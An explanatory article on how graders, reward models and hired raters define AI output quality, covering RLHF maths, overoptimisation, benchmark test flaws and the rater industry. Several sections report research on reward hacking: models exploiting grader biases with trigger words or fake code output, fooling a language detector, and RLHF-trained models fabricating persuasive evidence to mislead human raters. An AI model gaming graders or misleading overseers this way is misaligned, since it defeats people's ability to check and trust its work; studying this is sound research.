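# Third-party graders and how they define the quality of AI outputs

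## How a grader comes to define a good output

In machine learning, a grader is any person, model or program whose judgment a developer uses to measure the quality of an output. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, rely heavily on graders because much of what people ask these systems to do has no reference answer to check against. For example, someone has to judge whether an apology to a client strikes the right tone. Once a developer has trained a model on enough of these judgments, "good" in practice means whatever the graders scored highly. A third-party grader is neither the model being judged nor the team that builds it.

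### Four ways to specify quality

Suppose a developer wants a model that summarises news articles well. The developer could write rules requiring each summary to have fewer than a hundred words, make no claim that isn't in the article, and express no opinion. These rules are easy to apply, but a summary can satisfy all of them and still miss the point of the article. The developer could also have people write good summaries and train the model to imitate them. For some tasks, a program can check the output by comparing an answer with a stored one or running the model's code against tests, but this doesn't work for summaries. The remaining option is to show a grader two summaries and ask which is better.

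Developers rely on verdicts because judging an output is much easier than specifying what makes it good. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) traces the technique to problems that are hard to specify, and attributes much of the difficulty to preferences that people can't express. A person who couldn't write a good summary, or explain what makes one good, can often still pick the better of two. Verdicts also provide information that demonstrations lack. Imitation trains a model towards one particular text, a word or word fragment at a time, while a verdict covers the whole response and also identifies the response to avoid.

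Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, needed only 5,000 human comparisons to get good results on continuing a text in a positive or physically descriptive style. Their results on summarisation were more mixed and pointed to the main problem with graders. After 60,000 comparisons, the models had learned to skip irrelevant preamble and copy whole sentences from the article. The raters (human graders) scored these summaries very well, but the researchers suspected that the raters were using simple heuristics and that the models were exploiting them.

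### Who the third party is, and what the grade is for

Third-party graders vary a lot in how independent they are of the developer. They can be outside people, such as contractors, doctors, a product's own users, or members of the public who vote on answers. A grader can also be a separate language model, called a model grader, which reads an output and returns a score. The model grader may well come from the same company as the model it grades, in which case it is not independent. A developer can also buy grading as a service from another company, and may then know little about who did the grading or under what instructions. These categories overlap, since a vendor can sell access to either doctors or a model.

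How a grade is used matters as much as where it comes from. Grades used as a training signal change the model itself. Developers also use grades to choose between two finished versions of a model, releasing the one that scores better. When grades are used to accept finished work, a model on a long task keeps revising until the grader passes the result. A mistake in grading one finished report affects only that report, but a repeated mistake during training can affect every answer the model gives afterwards.

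### From verdicts to a training signal

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output without being shown a correct one, and a grader gives that output a numerical score, called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model to make high-reward outputs more likely and low-reward outputs less likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy. In one common version, group relative policy optimisation, the model answers the same prompt several times and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If every answer gets the same reward, even full marks, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

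Training of this kind needs far more scores than people can supply by hand, so developers usually collect a batch of human choices first and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The step from choices to numbers uses a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer gets a hidden score r, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

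P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a lead of 2 to about 88%. Training the reward model means finding the scores that make the raters' recorded choices most probable. In its basic form, the formula puts all answers to a prompt on a single scale, so it treats raters who disagree as one rater. It also has no term for why a rater preferred an answer, so if raters like long answers, long answers score higher.

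The policy then trains against the reward model. The objective is to maximise

average r(y) − β · KL(π, π₀)

where π is the policy, π₀ is the starting model, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's answers have moved from the starting model's. The number β sets the price of moving. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) gives the plain-language version: raise the estimated reward "without drifting too far from the original model". The penalty is there because the reward is a proxy, a stand-in for the quality that the developer actually wants, and a reward model is least trustworthy on outputs unlike those it learned from.

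This objective has an exact solution, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) sets out, crediting the two-step approach to Christiano and colleagues (2017):

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

Under this formula, the trained model's probability of giving an answer is the starting model's probability multiplied by an exponential of the answer's score, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Real training only approximates this. The score goes into the exponent whether or not the answer deserves it.

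### Quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a model grader's score as a sum, and the same sum works for human raters:

grade = true quality + bias + noise

Noise is the part of a score that varies at random, for example because a rater is tired or a model grader happens to sample a high score. Bias is a systematic tendency to reward something other than quality, such as length, flattery or a confident tone. Wang and colleagues say that reward hacking occurs when training raises average bias while average true quality stays flat or falls.

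Suppose a grader is biased toward answers that sound confident. Answer A has a true quality of 0.8 and doesn't trigger the bias, so its grade is 0.8. Answer B has a true quality of 0.6, but it sounds very confident, so the bias adds 0.3 and its grade is 0.9. The grader therefore ranks B above A, even though A is the better answer.

More grades don't correct the bias. If the two grades are treated as scores in the Bradley–Terry formula, which models the noise in comparisons, B's lead of 0.1 means that B wins about 52.5% of the time. A grader without the bias would have preferred A about 55% of the time. Either could easily come out ahead after a hundred votes, but B is almost certain to lead after ten thousand. The extra votes average out the noise, which makes the developer much more confident in the wrong answer.

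Training amplifies the bias. Suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often, and β is 0.1. Under the exact solution, the trained model gives B about 2.7 times as often as A. If the scores reflected only quality, it would give A about 7.4 times as often as B. The bias therefore multiplies B's odds by 20. Halving β, which lets the policy drift further, raises that multiplier to about 400. The penalty reduces the influence of bias and quality in the same proportion.

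The claim about noise has decent experimental support. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B, an open model, to write short Python programs and deliberately corrupted the rewards. With probability p, they inverted every test result for a whole group of answers to the same prompt. An inverted group pushes the model in exactly the opposite direction from an intact one, so the average push, before some technical limits on the size of updates, is (1 − 2p) times the clean push. At p = 0.2, it is 60% as strong and in the same direction. Average scores stayed within about one point of clean training at noise rates up to 20% and within about two points at 30%, but dropped substantially at 40%. The researchers caution that they had only 90 validation problems and that the confidence interval at 20% noise allows a loss of 2.9 points.

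They also redrew the noise each time the model received a prompt, which simulates a grader that errs at random rather than one that repeats the same mistake. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) objects that the errors in a real test suite are persistent and specific to particular tasks.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested the trick in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They used sums with certain answers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and added one fault at a time to an otherwise perfect grader. The figures are the percentage of new problems that the model got right in a single attempt.

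| Fault in the grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No fault | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of right answers, at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts anything within 10% of the right answer | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

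The faults in the last two rows both reward a single irrelevant word. When the grader rewarded "Certainly", the models mostly kept reasoning correctly and put the word at the front. Almost every output then got full marks, which left little to learn from. When the grader rewarded "python", the models took up the whole pattern of behaviour that tends to come with the word, which in this case led to bad arithmetic. They wrote something that looked like code, followed it with a block that looked like the program's output, and filled in an arbitrary number.

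Among grading errors that followed a pattern, rejecting correct answers generally did less damage than accepting wrong ones. When a grader rejected correct answers containing a common formatting mark, both models still scored within about half a point of clean training. In an extreme version, the grader rejected every correct answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving, while OLMo learned to fool the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. A bias also affects training only if the model produces outputs that trigger it. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the fault triggered by that word had no effect. The damage is therefore hard to predict from an error rate measured before training, since the rate can start near zero and training can still collapse.

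These results come from small models with planted faults on one kind of sum, though the main pattern held when the team repeated the experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model. Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and also concluded that the structure of a grader's errors matters more than their rate. Bias usually does more harm than random noise, but the survey includes exceptions. In one study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of its rewards were randomly flipped. In another, naturally leaky unit tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but barely changed accuracy on held-out problems.

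Averaging out noise also requires many grades. Training produces thousands of them, but a grader that decides whether one finished report is acceptable may return only one verdict, so the noise in that verdict doesn't average out.

### Automatic checks are graders too

Even when a program can check a task, someone has to write the check, and it can make mistakes. Researchers call training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based checkers of mathematical answers are almost always right when they accept an answer, but they reject between 7% and 14% of correct answers on average, often because of formatting. For example, a checker that compares text will reject "0.5" if the stored answer is "1/2". Unit tests, the small programs that check whether code works, tend to make the opposite mistake and accept code that is wrong.

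The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model reads a bug description and changes the code, which must then pass a set of hidden tests. OpenAI curated the benchmark in 2024 to exclude unfair tests, with three expert engineers reviewing each candidate problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found 59.4% of the 138 flawed.

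OpenAI's summary attributes that whole figure to tests that reject correct solutions, but the breakdown is a bit more mixed: 35.5% of the audited problems had tests that required particular implementation details, 18.8% had tests for features that the description never mentioned, and 5.1% had other defects. In one problem, from the code checker pylint, the tests import a function called get_annotation. The description doesn't mention that name, so a correct fix that calls the function something else fails. OpenAI audited only problems that models struggled with. It found about 82 flawed ones, or 16% of the full benchmark.

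Flaws like these affect some models more than others. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests required a parameter named edit_only that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model recalled it from Django's release notes in its written reasoning. A model that fixes the bug without remembering the original fix may still fail such tests. In the sum above, the advantage from remembering counts as bias because it consistently raises scores for something other than skill.

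OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Some of the broken tasks have tests that are too lenient. In 9.4% of the benchmark, the main fault human reviewers chose most often was poor coverage, which lets an incomplete fix pass. Other tasks have tests that are too strict. OpenAI's explanation is that these tests were written to validate one specific change as part of a collaboration between people, rather than to assess someone's ability.

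A patch can pass a benchmark's tests and still not be good enough to merge. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified problems. The maintainers covered three of the benchmark's twelve projects and didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. After adjusting for that, METR found that maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Averaged over the five models, the maintainers' pass rate was 24 percentage points below the tests'. The maintainers rejected some patches over style or project standards, and others because they broke other code or didn't fix the bug.

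METR does not take this as a limit on what the models can do. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can normally revise. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, now about a year old. The reviewers also worked without the projects' usual automated checks.

The two investigations seem to disagree about how often tests reject valid patches, but both are probably right. METR showed the maintainers 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid patch. OpenAI found dozens of problems whose tests could reject one, but it searched among the problems that models kept failing, where unfair tests would be more common. OpenAI also counted problems whose tests could reject good work, while METR counted good work that the tests had in fact rejected, in a small sample.

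The 68% is perhaps the most awkward number in the study. The projects had already accepted those patches once, but their own maintainers didn't approve about a third of them the second time. Maintainers are graders too, with noise and presumably bias of their own, and there is no perfect grader to check them against.

### Evidence or target

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. This can happen with grades because a grade is the sum of quality, bias and noise. Before anyone trains on the grade, most of the difference between high and low grades may well come from quality, in which case the grade is decent evidence of quality. Training reinforces whatever raises the grade, including the bias. If quality is hard to improve and the bias is easy to trigger, more and more of the later gains come from the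 bias. With enough training, true quality can fall while the grade keeps rising, which researchers call overoptimisation.

A grade from any grader, whether a contractor, a doctor, a crowd of voters or another model, can stop being evidence of quality once it becomes the target, and the grade alone can't show whether this has happened. To find out, a developer needs a reference panel, a stronger set of graders who only check results and whose grades are never used to train the model. If the panel's grades rise along with the training grade, the model is probably getting better, but if only the training grade rises, the model has been learning to satisfy the grader. METR's maintainers served as the reference panel for the SWE-bench tests, and they can keep doing so only as long as nobody trains a model on what they accept.

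## Contract raters and the training of InstructGPT

Training a general-purpose assistant on hired raters' judgments largely goes back to InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI described in 2022. OpenAI started from GPT-3, which had learned to predict the next word of web text and often continued a request instead of carrying it out. When asked in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 produced more story requests. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues had already trained models on human comparisons for narrow tasks such as summarisation. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) applied the method to whatever OpenAI's customers typed in, from advertising copy to questions about code.

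### Hiring and instructing the raters

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive text, such as toxic or political passages, and ranked several answers to the same prompt. The researchers did both tasks too and measured how often each candidate agreed with them. Candidates also wrote replies to sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored out of 7, and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt they could recognise sensitive speech. The rough cut-offs were 75% agreement and a score of 6, though the final choice was subjective. Someone whose judgment differed a lot from the researchers' was therefore unlikely to become a rater.

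The written instructions defined a good answer as helpful, truthful and harmless. A helpful answer follows the user's intention and doesn't assume that "football" means American football. A truthful answer rejects a false premise, such as that Hillary Clinton went to jail. A harmless answer doesn't denigrate people or give bad real-world advice. When the three conflicted, truthfulness and harmlessness usually came first. Helpfulness came first if an answer was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and on a subject with lower stakes than medicine or law. In borderline cases, raters asked themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

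Those rules applied to the final evaluations. When the raters produced the training data, they put helpfulness first, because doing otherwise would have required difficult decisions about when the model should refuse a request. Ouyang and colleagues say that truthfulness and harmlessness were what they really cared about. The reward model therefore learned from a different standard than the one the researchers used to judge the finished model.

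The researchers told raters to reward epistemic humility, meaning a willingness to admit uncertainty, and they suspect this is partly why InstructGPT hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that no one could accurately predict the result and listed factors such as the density of the cannonball.

### From rankings to a trained model

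Contractors first wrote good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a rater then ranked between four and nine model-written answers from best to worst. Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons, because ordering K answers produces K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Four answers give 6 comparisons and nine give 36, so the full set contained between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs before the researchers dropped ties.

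They fitted a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to these pairs, using the Bradley–Terry formula. For each pair, the quantity to minimise is

loss = −ln P(preferred beats rejected)

If the reward model scores the preferred answer 2 points higher, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores the rejected answer 2 points higher, the loss is about 2.13, and training shifts the scores to correct the mistake. Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, and when the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, meaning it learned the particular examples too closely. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

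In the last stage, the model wrote 256,000 answers to about 31,000 customer prompts, and the reward model scored them with no human grading. Proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning algorithm, then adjusted the model towards higher scores, with a penalty (β = 0.02) for drifting from the starting model. The researchers also mixed in some ordinary text prediction, because without it the model got worse at standard tests such as reading comprehension.

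Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, they found made-up information in 21% of InstructGPT's answers and 41% of GPT-3's.

### What the raters agreed on

The training raters agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. OpenAI also hired raters from the same vendors without a screening test. These raters produced no training data and agreed slightly more often, at 77%. Ouyang and colleagues consider these rates quite high for such a complex task, since researchers on an earlier summarisation project agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

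An average agreement rate of 73% can reflect very different patterns of disagreement, though. Every comparison might split the raters about 84 to 16, giving each one a clear majority. Or the raters might be unanimous on 45% of comparisons and evenly divided on the rest, leaving more than half with no majority answer. For most of the training data, nobody could tell which pattern applied, because OpenAI usually paid only one contractor to label each comparison.

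Disagreement among raters matters because the reward model scores all answers on a single scale. Suppose users ask whether to rent or buy a home, and the possible answers are "rent", "buy", "it depends", and a refusal. Half the raters think renting is right and rank "rent" first, then "it depends", the refusal, and "buy". The other half think buying is right and rank "buy" first, then "it depends", the refusal, and "rent". "It depends" beats the refusal every time and wins half of its other comparisons. "Rent" and "buy" each win half of all their comparisons. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these results puts "it depends" about 0.53 points ahead of both "rent" and "buy", although no rater ranked it first.

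Training then magnifies the lead. Under the exact solution with β = 0.02, a lead of 0.53 multiplies the odds of "it depends" by more than 100 billion. Real training stops far short of that but pushes in the same direction. Everyone's second choice may be a decent compromise, but here it wins because of the arithmetic of the fit, without OpenAI or the raters having decided on it. With only two answers and a 60–40 split, the majority's choice gets a lead of about 0.41, and training pushes the model towards giving that answer to everyone. Ouyang and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that when a text disproportionately affects a minority group, raters from that group should perhaps count for more.

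The OpenAI researchers who trained InstructGPT say that raters, researchers and customers all influenced the preferences it learned. The raters were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. Among the 19 who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% were Bangladeshi and 17% were American. The researchers wrote the raters' instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. OpenAI's customers chose the prompts, and most of them came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees, which tilted it towards the company's networks. The raters had to guess what these customers wanted and couldn't see where an answer would be used. The researchers don't claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences, and they say that no model can match everyone's preferences.

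### How far a reward model can be pushed

InstructGPT's drift penalty was meant to limit overoptimisation, but measuring overoptimisation directly takes a very large number of human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labellers with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and defined its score, the "gold" reward, as true quality. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on most of those pairs. Finally, they optimised answers against a proxy and used the gold model to check whether the answers had improved.

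The team optimised in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the model writes n answers and the team keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning updates the model itself, which best-of-n selection does not. For both methods, the team measured the distance from the starting model as d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For best-of-n selection, the KL divergence can be calculated from n alone, as ln n − (n − 1)/n.

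The average gold reward R, counted from zero at the starting model, followed two curves:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and between reward models. (The paper calls them α and β, but β already stands for the drift penalty here.) Roughly, a is the early gain from following the proxy, and b is how quickly that gain wears off. The gold reward peaks where its slope is zero, which is at d = a/2b for best-of-n and d = e^(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. For best-of-n, the gold reward at the peak is a²/4b.

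Take a = 1 and b = 0.25, values invented for this example. The best-of-n curve then looks like this:

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 (peak) |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Choosing from four answers captures almost two thirds of the peak gain. By 60,000 answers, a third of the peak gain has been lost, even though the winning answer's proxy score can only rise as answers are added. At about 24 million answers, the selected answer would be no better on average than one picked at random. If b were half as large, the peak would be twice as high and would come at about 24 million answers. In the experiments, b fell smoothly as the reward model got bigger.

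The team chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and the curve then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Results for individual questions are less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score (0.23) out of ten was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The top answer out of 100 was about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The top answer out of 30,000 was about a pothole and had the highest gold score, 0.55.

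Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall in average true quality mostly to answers that no longer resemble the ones the proxy learned from. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the proxy will keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Random error in the proxy doesn't explain the fall. If quality and noise were independent, followed bell curves and varied by the same amount, half of every gain in the proxy score would be a real gain in quality, so true quality would rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall.

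With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than guessing, and repeating the same comparisons during training didn't make up for the shortage. The drift penalty gave no measurable improvement in the gold reward reached at a given distance. It acted much like stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. Fresh comparisons look more promising. If a developer covers the same distance in k rounds and uses fresh comparisons to train a new reward model for each, the reinforcement learning formula predicts an extra gold reward of b·d·ln k. This assumes that a and b stay the same and that the distances add up. The researchers tested neither assumption over several rounds.

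The basic pattern has held up in later work, although the exact curve is less settled. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends it to methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold reward. The reinforcement learning curve fits well there, but so does a simple quadratic in d. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They derived a new law that accounts for the proxy's accuracy, which depends on how many comparisons it learned from. The law fit with R² values of 97% to 99%, and it held when they varied the noise and the optimisation method.

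All three studies use a model as the final judge. They measure how far a proxy departs from the labels, but not how far the labels depart from what people actually want, which would require studying the raters. Gao and colleagues call this omission the main limitation of their work.

### Errors that raters share

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo asked one group of crowdworkers to score answers from 1 to 5 and another to mark specific errors in them. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, perhaps because a false claim is harder to spot than a refusal.

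The researchers then had models answer the same kinds of prompt in either a cautious or an assertive tone, using an instruction that the raters couldn't see. Excluding refusals, the raters marked factual errors in 7.1% of the cautious answers and 2.2% of the assertive ones. When the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves, they found errors in 12.5% of the cautious answers and 24.6% of the assertive ones. So the raters missed most of the errors in the assertive answers and wrongly judged those answers to be more accurate than the cautious ones, even though they were instructed to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google.

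The exact size of the gap is uncertain. The researchers checked only 300 answers, about 60 for each of five styles, and they already had a hypothesis. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. The evidence that training on preferences makes models more assertive is weaker still, because it comes mostly from comparing Llama 2 with Cohere's Command models, which differ in many other ways.

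*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) directly tested the effect of training with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The researchers chose tasks with known answers so that they could compare what raters approved with what was correct. In the reading task, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people recruited through Upwork had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could write and run their own tests. The raters didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training, and they earned more for correct judgments.

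The team trained the reading model against two reward models. One had learned from people who judged similar arguments without a time limit, and the other from public votes on chatbot answers. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. A pilot study had found that raters typically wrote two or three simple tests, so the team rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests available.

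| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs approved before training (%) | After training (%) | Change in overall approval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, untimed judgments | 41.0 | 65.1 | +6.0 |
| Reading, public votes | 46.7 | 70.2 | +9.4 |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6 | 47.9 | +14.3 |

Training barely changed how often the outputs were correct. In the first row, the raters' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. They weren't trying less hard, since in the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs and wrote slightly more tests.

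The wrong answers had become more convincing. Before training, the reading model's argument might start out supporting one answer and end up supporting the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent, and the evidence it made up was more persuasive. One invented quotation was full of statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, which a rater cited as a reason to agree. The programs became harder to read, so raters depended more on their own tests. One wrong program passed every test a rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set and was easier to recognize as wrong.

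A control experiment suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model got better at the tasks, and its remaining errors misled people far less often.

The time limit probably accounts for some of the effect. The reading passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is too much to read properly in three minutes, so raters had to rely on the model's argument. Both models also had only 7 billion parameters and were far weaker than current ones. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes on these tasks, but the study can't show whether its remaining mistakes would be easier or harder to spot. Hosking and colleagues had suggested that training raters and giving them incentives might reduce such errors. Wen and colleagues gave their raters practice examples and bonuses for accuracy, but training the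 model still made the raters worse at catching its mistakes.

These results also limit what OpenAI's check with new raters can show. The new raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training raters did. Reward models trained on the choices of four fifths of the training raters predicted the remaining fifth's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the raters they had learned from. This is good evidence that InstructGPT hadn't simply learned the quirks of 40 people. But if most people trust a confident tone, new raters will too, and their approval will rise along with the original raters'. To catch that kind of error, a reference panel needs an advantage the training raters lacked, such as more time. The correct answers in the reading task came from groups of three to five people with no time limit.

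## The companies that supply graders

InstructGPT needed only about 40 raters. By 2026, recruiting and managing raters had become a large industry. *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, a February 2026 CNN report by Gold, quotes an analyst's estimate that the industry is worth at least $17 billion.

Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 of the workers for *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026), a feature in The Verge and New York Magazine. ifeng published a Chinese translation, *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), in October. Dzieza writes that Scale AI and Surge AI originally hired thousands of people to write model answers for chatbots and score the chatbots' own attempts. Chatbots trained on those scores became good at sounding clever but weren't reliable enough to be very useful. Programming was an exception, because a computer can check whether code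 runs. AI developers therefore started paying other professionals to write the closest equivalent to such a test for their own fields.

That test is usually a rubric, a written list of criteria for a good answer. An expert writes it once, and a model grader can apply it to thousands of answers. Suppliers also sell ideal answers, known as golden outputs, and step-by-step explanations of how an expert reached them. Some sell reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model can practise. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* gives the example of a working copy of PowerPoint that comes with a rubric for judging the slides. The supplier might hire management consultants and designers to write that rubric.

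Mercor, founded in 2023, began as a recruitment site that matched overseas engineers with technology companies. It changed course because AI developers kept asking it for professionals who could produce training data. Its revenue has clearly grown fast, but the published figures conflict too much for the exact numbers to be reliable. Forbes Hrvatska's *S 22 godine osnovali startup i postali milijarderi* puts annual revenue above $1 billion in September 2025, while Gold's report, five months later, gives over $500 million. Bianet, a Turkish news site, gives about $2 billion for June 2026, before costs, up from $760 million four months earlier. Some of these figures may include money that Mercor passes on to its experts.

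### From recruitment to review

One of the workers Dzieza interviewed, whom he calls Katya, had lost her job in content marketing to automation. She answered an advert for copywriting, which led to a video interview with an AI called Melvin. A few weeks later, Mercor offered her work. She had to sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software on her computer.

Mercor then added her to a Slack channel where several hundred people were already working on the same project. Each person made up a request that a user might send to a chatbot, wrote the ideal answer, and listed in detail what made it ideal. Each task took several hours. Other workers reviewed the result, and on some projects workers only grade rubrics or apply them to a chatbot's answers.

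Developers often want rubrics only for problems that their models can't yet solve, so workers also have to write "stumpers", requests that make a model fail. For the most elaborate projects, Mercor has teams of lawyers, bankers or consultants act out a business, such as a fictional mining company deciding whether to go into data centres. Each team produces a hundred or more emails, forecasts and presentations. A second team uses these to set problems that the model can't solve, then writes the rubrics and golden outputs.

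According to Gold, Mercor's medical experts consult colleagues in the same field before they settle on a rubric. Alice Chiao, an emergency doctor, draws on cases from her career and steps in when an answer seems misleading, alarmist or unsafe. Mercor had less success with comedy. It hired writers from the Harvard Lampoon, a student humour magazine, to write jokes and rubrics, but people disagree about what is funny. Foody, Mercor's chief executive, concluded that the company needed experts on how humour varies from place to place. InstructGPT had the same problem with using a single scale for everyone, and hiring better-qualified raters doesn't solve it.

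Pay varies widely. Surge paid around $30 an hour on its DataAnnotation platform, according to *Feeding the machine*, a feature from late 2025. Katya's advert offered at least $45 an hour. Mercor pays poets $150, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, and some specialists earn several hundred. Hourly rates overstate what workers take home because they aren't paid while they wait for tasks. One of Bianet's interviewees went from billing 20 hours a week to three hours in her final two weeks, after the number of people on her project tripled. In April 2026, Scale agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that, among other things, it hadn't paid workers for waiting time and had misclassified them as contractors.

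### What graders and buyers don't know

Katya never learned whose model she was training. Managers referred only to "the client", and projects had code names. Workers who find out who the client is may not tell anyone, even colleagues on the same project. They are so afraid of breaking these rules that in public forums they invent code names for the code names, such as "Poe" for a project called Raven. Clients are sometimes named, though. Defector's *How I Became Highly Educated Grist For The AI Mill* describes an academic's job offer through Mercor that named the client as xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

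The secrecy protects the developer's plans, but it can make the grades worse. A medical answer that suits a doctor may be dangerous for a parent, and a grader who doesn't know what the product is for has to guess which standard applies. InstructGPT's raters could ask OpenAI's researchers questions. Bianet's interviewee describes team leaders, some with their Slack status set to "No DMs!", who rarely answered questions about changes to the guidelines.

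Buyers don't always know who is doing the grading. Forbes Hrvatska reports that the Mercor manager in charge of work for Anthropic, the developer of Claude, hired his brother and father as "experts" and paid them hundreds of thousands of dollars. Former employees also suspected that North Korean operatives had used stolen identities to get work on American developers' projects. Mercor says it recovered the money the manager paid out and that the fraud caused its clients no financial loss. It has since hired a specialist company to verify identities. The suspected North Koreans were apparently among Mercor's best programmers, so Anthropic couldn't have learned much about the quality of their work from an identity check.

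### Paying for speed

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom worked out what happens when a job has several parts and the employer can measure only some of them. Suppose a rater can put effort into speed or into care, and the supplier pays

pay = a + s · (effort on speed) + c · (effort on care)

where a is a fixed amount and s and c are the rewards for each unit of effort. Suppose also that only the total amount of effort tires the rater. Moving one unit from care to speed then changes the rater's pay by s − c and costs nothing extra. If s is larger than c, a rater who cares only about pay and effort puts everything into speed. If the supplier can't measure care, c is zero, so any reward for speed at all draws effort away from care.

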